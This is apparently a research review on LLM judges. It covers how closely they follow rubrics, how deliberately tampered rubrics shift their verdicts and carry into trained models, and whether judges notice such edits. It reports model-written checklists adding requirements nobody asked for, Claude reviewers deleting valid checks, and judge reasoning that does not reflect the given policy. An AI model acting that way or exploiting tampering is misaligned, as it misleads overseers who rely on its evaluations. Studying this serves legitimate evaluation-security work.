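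*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating these explanations by having judges rank the same kinds of answers under 50 different written principles. Four language models produced the reference rankings by consensus, and two people checked each one. The table shows how often each judge ordered a pair of answers correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% |
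| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher than the much smaller Nano version, which is the best evidence here that stronger judges follow instructions more closely. However, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three of the four models behind the reference rankings, so the benchmark may favour them. Gemini's low score is also hard to interpret, because the setup may have suited it badly. On a different benchmark in the same study, it got only 36.6% of the maths pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

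A bigger problem is that a judge can do fairly well on this benchmark without reading the principle. One principle in the pool from which Yu and colleagues drew the test set favours answers with "a clear, well-organized information flow", which most judges would prefer anyway. A version of their own 8-billion-parameter judge, trained and tested without any principles, still reached 67.4%, keeping more than half of the full model's advantage over guessing. Part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Nano could therefore be a gap in general judgement.

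Training made a large difference with model size held fixed. Reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples, using principles that weren't in the test, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.3% to 81.9%, almost level with GPT-4.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead lowered the score to 62.3%. The reinforcement-trained judge fell to 73.9% when its written reasoning was turned off, so reasoning seems to help a judge apply a principle. That drop may overstate the benefit, because the judge had learned to answer only after reasoning.

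OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) separates size from policy training more cleanly. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of OpenAI's open reasoning models that the company trained further to label content under whatever policy a developer supplies. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once and counted as correct only if it labelled the content correctly under all of them:

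| | 20B | 120B |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 43.6% | 46.3% |

Policy training added 11.5 points to the smaller model's score and 13.8 to the larger model's. The larger model scored only 0.4 points higher than the smaller one without policy training and 2.7 points higher with it. Even the 20B safeguard model did about as well as GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model that scored 43.2%. Policy training did far more than size to make these models follow a given policy, so someone worried about tampering should perhaps look at a judge's training before its size.

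Training a judge on policies doesn't always teach it to follow the particular rules it is given. DynaGuard, the specialized guardrail, usually kept its verdict after Li and colleagues deleted the relevant rule. But when they removed the whole policy, it called nearly every conversation safe, as did the two general-purpose judges. DynaGuard had apparently learned to look for violations whenever it had a policy, without relying enough on the specific rules in it.

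One measure points against the idea that reasoning judges stick more closely to their rubrics. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the separate criteria. They fit

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β_k f_k + error

where f₁ to f_k are the judge's scores on the criteria, and also try a version with squares and interactions. The result is the share of variation in verdicts that the better model explains. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), this share ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, which is not one.

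The difference is large, but it isn't clear that GPT-4o-mini followed the rubric better. A judge that forms an overall impression and then fills in matching scores for every criterion would get a share close to 1, even though the criteria didn't influence its verdict. Noise in the reasoning judge's scores would also lower its share. The measure shows whether a judge's scores fit together, but a tampered rubric could change all of them at once.

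### Three judges under tampered rubrics

Ding and colleagues tested whether tampered rubrics would lower judges' agreement with human preferences in one area while leaving it roughly unchanged on a benchmark. The table shows the drop in agreement, in percentage points, on two helpfulness tests and two harmlessness tests.

| Judge | Real-world questions | Creative writing | RMB (harmlessness) | SafeRLHF (harmlessness) |
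|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.5 | 4.6 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.2 | 2.1 | 21.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 18.8 | 3.9 |

Qwen3-14B usually lost the most, which is unsurprising because the rubrics were fitted to it. The other two judges also had losses, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, so size doesn't make a judge immune. These results don't show whether a larger judge is more or less vulnerable, because nobody fitted a rubric to DeepSeek.

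Points lost are also a slightly misleading measure, because the judges started at different levels. On RMB, DeepSeek lost the fewest points, but it started at 73.1% agreement with people, while the other two started at about 82%. A judge that guesses would agree half the time. DeepSeek lost 81% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 86% for Qwen and 67% for Gemma.

Some of the smaller losses may have little to do with tampering. Ding and colleagues also tested rubrics revised only to do well on the benchmark. On SafeRLHF, DeepSeek lost 3.8 points with such a rubric, practically the same as with the tampered one. On RMB, such a rubric raised DeepSeek's agreement by 8.1 points, so ordinary revision can't explain the large loss with the tampered rubric there.

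A second set of rubrics, fitted to the smaller Gemma-3-12B, gives a better idea of how a stronger judge might fare:

| Judge | Real-world questions | Creative writing | RMB (harmlessness) | SafeRLHF (harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

On helpfulness, DeepSeek lost more than the judge the rubrics were made for, as the responsiveness view would predict. On harmlessness, it lost much less than that judge. The larger Gemma lost more than the smaller one on two tests and less on the other two. With 1,000 test pairs per setting, gaps of a few points between judges could be due to chance, but the gaps on RMB are too large for that.

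Although DeepSeek resisted tampering on harmlessness, it lost 18.8 points on the same RMB test under the rubric fitted to Qwen, so it had no general protection in that area. The resistance might mean that its judgments are harder to shift on safety than on helpfulness, but the content of the edit seems to have mattered at least as much as the strength of the judge. These results don't cover judges that reason at length, because Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with thinking off and tested no reasoning-trained judge.

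### Models trained on the labels, and voting

The damage carried over into models trained on the tampered judge's labels. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred the Llama model trained on those labels to the one trained on labels from the original rubric:

| Training data | Prompts used for comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark area only | Benchmark area | 43.1% | 33.7% |
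| Affected area only | Affected area | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark area | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Affected area | 43.0% | 34.1% |

In the first row, the judge labelled only the kind of data on which its agreement with people had held up, but the model trained on those labels was still clearly worse. Two sets of labels can agree with people equally often and still contain different mistakes. If the mistakes under one rubric all favour very short answers, for example, training can teach the model to prefer them too. An unchanged benchmark score is therefore not enough to show that a rubric is safe to use for training.

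Qwen3-14B produced all of these labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger judge would pass on more of the damage. A stronger judge might apply the tampered rubric more consistently, which would make its mistakes a clearer pattern for the trained model to learn, but this is speculation.

A majority vote of the three judges helped only a little, reducing the losses from 9.5, 4.6, 27.9 and 7.1 points to 5.8, 4.1, 25.7 and 7.0. Gemma-3-27B alone did better than the vote on three of the four tests. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, but here all three read the same tampered rubric.

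Even these small gains may be overstated, because Ding and colleagues compared the vote with Qwen's agreement under the original rubric. If a vote under the original rubric would have done better than Qwen alone, the vote lost more than these figures suggest. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark before accepting it worked better in three of the four settings, reducing the losses to between 2.5 and 4.8 points, but it did not reduce the 27.9-point loss on RMB.

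### When the rubric matters more than the judge

The weakest judge may already follow a detailed checklist so closely that a stronger one has little room to follow it more closely. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 grade reports about security weaknesses in made-up cloud systems. The experimenters planted the weaknesses, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the three judges for the correct reports.

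| Rubric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria, just an overall verdict | 100% | 100% |
| Hand-written checklist | 95.8% | 100% |
| Checklist written by a model | 0% | 4.2% |
| General 1-to-5 scale, pass only at 5 | 12.5% | 79.2% |

Changing the checklist moved the pass rate by more than 90 points, while changing the judge moved it by about four points, or one report. The model-written checklist included requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness, and all three judges enforced them. A report had to satisfy every check to pass, so small errors add up. If a checklist had ten checks and each independently failed 5% of correct reports, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct reports would pass.

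Nobody designed that checklist to do harm, but a deliberate edit could have the same effect. Such an edit would also be easy to miss, because a similar checklist that passed only 5.6% of correct reports would still score 89% accuracy on a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed.

The judges differed greatly when the rubric left more to their judgment. On the general scale, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, because the stronger models were more likely to give a 5. With no criteria, all three passed most reports that had missed a planted weakness, and Sonnet passed all of them. A vague rubric therefore gives more influence to a judge's own standards, which may or may not be good.

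This fits other evidence that much of the verdict can be predicted from the rubric. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the health criteria, without any answers. It predicted their judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy (which gives passes and fails equal weight) of 80% to 88%. A simple explanation is that some criteria are much harder to satisfy than others, and someone who edits a rubric can exploit this.

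The choice of model mattered most in the tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, but their judges came from many developers, while the three Claude judges come from one. Most of their changes to the prompt and scale also did not change the standard for judging. The exception was the most detailed prompt, which made verdicts stricter. The two studies are compatible if judges from one developer apply an explicit checklist in much the same way and models from different developers disagree when the task leaves room for judgement.

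### From obedience to vulnerability

If stronger judges follow their instructions more faithfully, they should be easier to steer with a tampered rubric. Nothing marks such a rubric as tampered, so a more faithful judge will also follow the tampered instructions more faithfully.

The first step has some support. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested followed the switch from a strict policy to a lenient one, though the flagship changed no more verdicts than a smaller model from the same family. Developers also want judges to obey the rubric. Yu and colleagues used one written principle as the only source of reward for training Qwen3-8B, and the model learned to decline harmful requests more gently. A principle written with bad intent could presumably have shaped the model just as effectively.

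The weak step is the move from instructions in general to tampered ones. A capable judge might notice that an edit conflicts with the rubric's purpose, for example if a rubric for helpfulness starts to penalize useful information. It could then ignore the edit or report it. Let a be the chance that a judge applies the edit as written if it has no objection, and n the chance that it notices the conflict and refuses to go along. The edit succeeds with probability

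a × (1 − n)

Suppose, for illustration, that a weaker judge has a = 50% and never objects, while a stronger one has a = 90%. The stronger judge is easier to steer unless its objection rate n is above 1 − 50/90, or about 44%. If it objects 20% of the time, the edit succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker judge.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the edit. Fully reversing the criteria confuses a weak judge, so strength makes a big difference to a, but a reversal is also the easiest edit to notice. A change of emphasis is harder to notice, and n may be close to zero for every judge. On a checklist of simple questions, a is close to 100% for both Haiku and Opus, so Opus can't be much easier to steer than Haiku, and it would be harder to steer if it were better at noticing bad rubrics.

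Stronger models do seem better at resisting instructions from the wrong source. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make a model say a phrase that the system message restricted. The 120B gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the 20B model 64%. After policy training, these figures fell to 73% and 51%, so the training that made the models better at applying policies also made them somewhat easier to hijack. In this test, the models could recognize an attempt because it appeared in the user's message. A tampered rubric comes with the owner's authority, so a judge could detect the tampering only from the rubric's content.

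### Would a judge notice?

The evidence on whether judges notice tampering is indirect and mostly discouraging. Ding and colleagues showed original and tampered rubrics side by side, unlabelled, and asked which was better. Two language models consistently preferred the tampered versions, and people favoured them too. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3, lost accuracy as a judge when it used the same tampered rubrics. If a direct comparison doesn't reveal the problem, a judge that sees only the tampered version is even less likely to find it.

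Individual verdicts can look reasonable as well. In one example, a user asks how a startup founder might describe their work at a party. The first answer gives one introduction, and the second gives two and a remark on tone. People preferred the second answer, and so did the judge under the original rubric. Under the tampered rubric, which favoured directness, the judge wrote that the extra material was helpful but went beyond the request, and picked the first answer. Many untampered rubrics ask for brevity, so it's hard to say that the judge should have objected.

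Some evidence about reasoning judges comes from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which studies rubrics that list criteria without specifying how to trade them off. Such a rubric doesn't determine a winner when one answer is safer and the other more concise. Judges without reasoning picked a winner anyway, using majority rules that weren't in the rubric. When a frontier reasoning judge evaluated the text of real responses, it also failed to state the trade-off it was making. A missing weight differs from a malicious edit, and the judge may have detected the gap without reporting it. But an owner who relies on judges to report problems with a rubric would not have learned about the gap.

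Strong models don't necessarily do better when asked to look for faults. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Claude models reviewed rubrics for gaps and ambiguity and then revised them. They added requirements to a hand-written rubric until the share of correct reports it passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, which had been improved using human labels, they deleted the one check that caught unexpected omissions, calling it "vague". Of the 186 checks they deleted across these revisions, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had wrongly failed a correct report. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku all made this kind of mistake. A judge that makes such mistakes might object to a good criterion and accept a bad one.

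Reading the judge's reasoning isn't a reliable check either. OpenAI warns that the safeguard models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. The reasoning might show no sign of a tampered clause that affected the verdict, or it might include a rule that the rubric never contained.

These experiments may underestimate how well a strong judge could resist a tampered rubric. The judges that Ding and colleagues tested had to answer A or B, and the Claude judges had to answer yes or no to each check, so none had a proper way to object to a criterion. A fairer test would tell judges of different strengths what the rubric is for and let them flag a criterion instead of applying it. It would also need to include honest rubrics with unusual or strict requirements, because otherwise a judge that flagged everything would appear secure, even though it would also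 block its owner's changes to the rubric.
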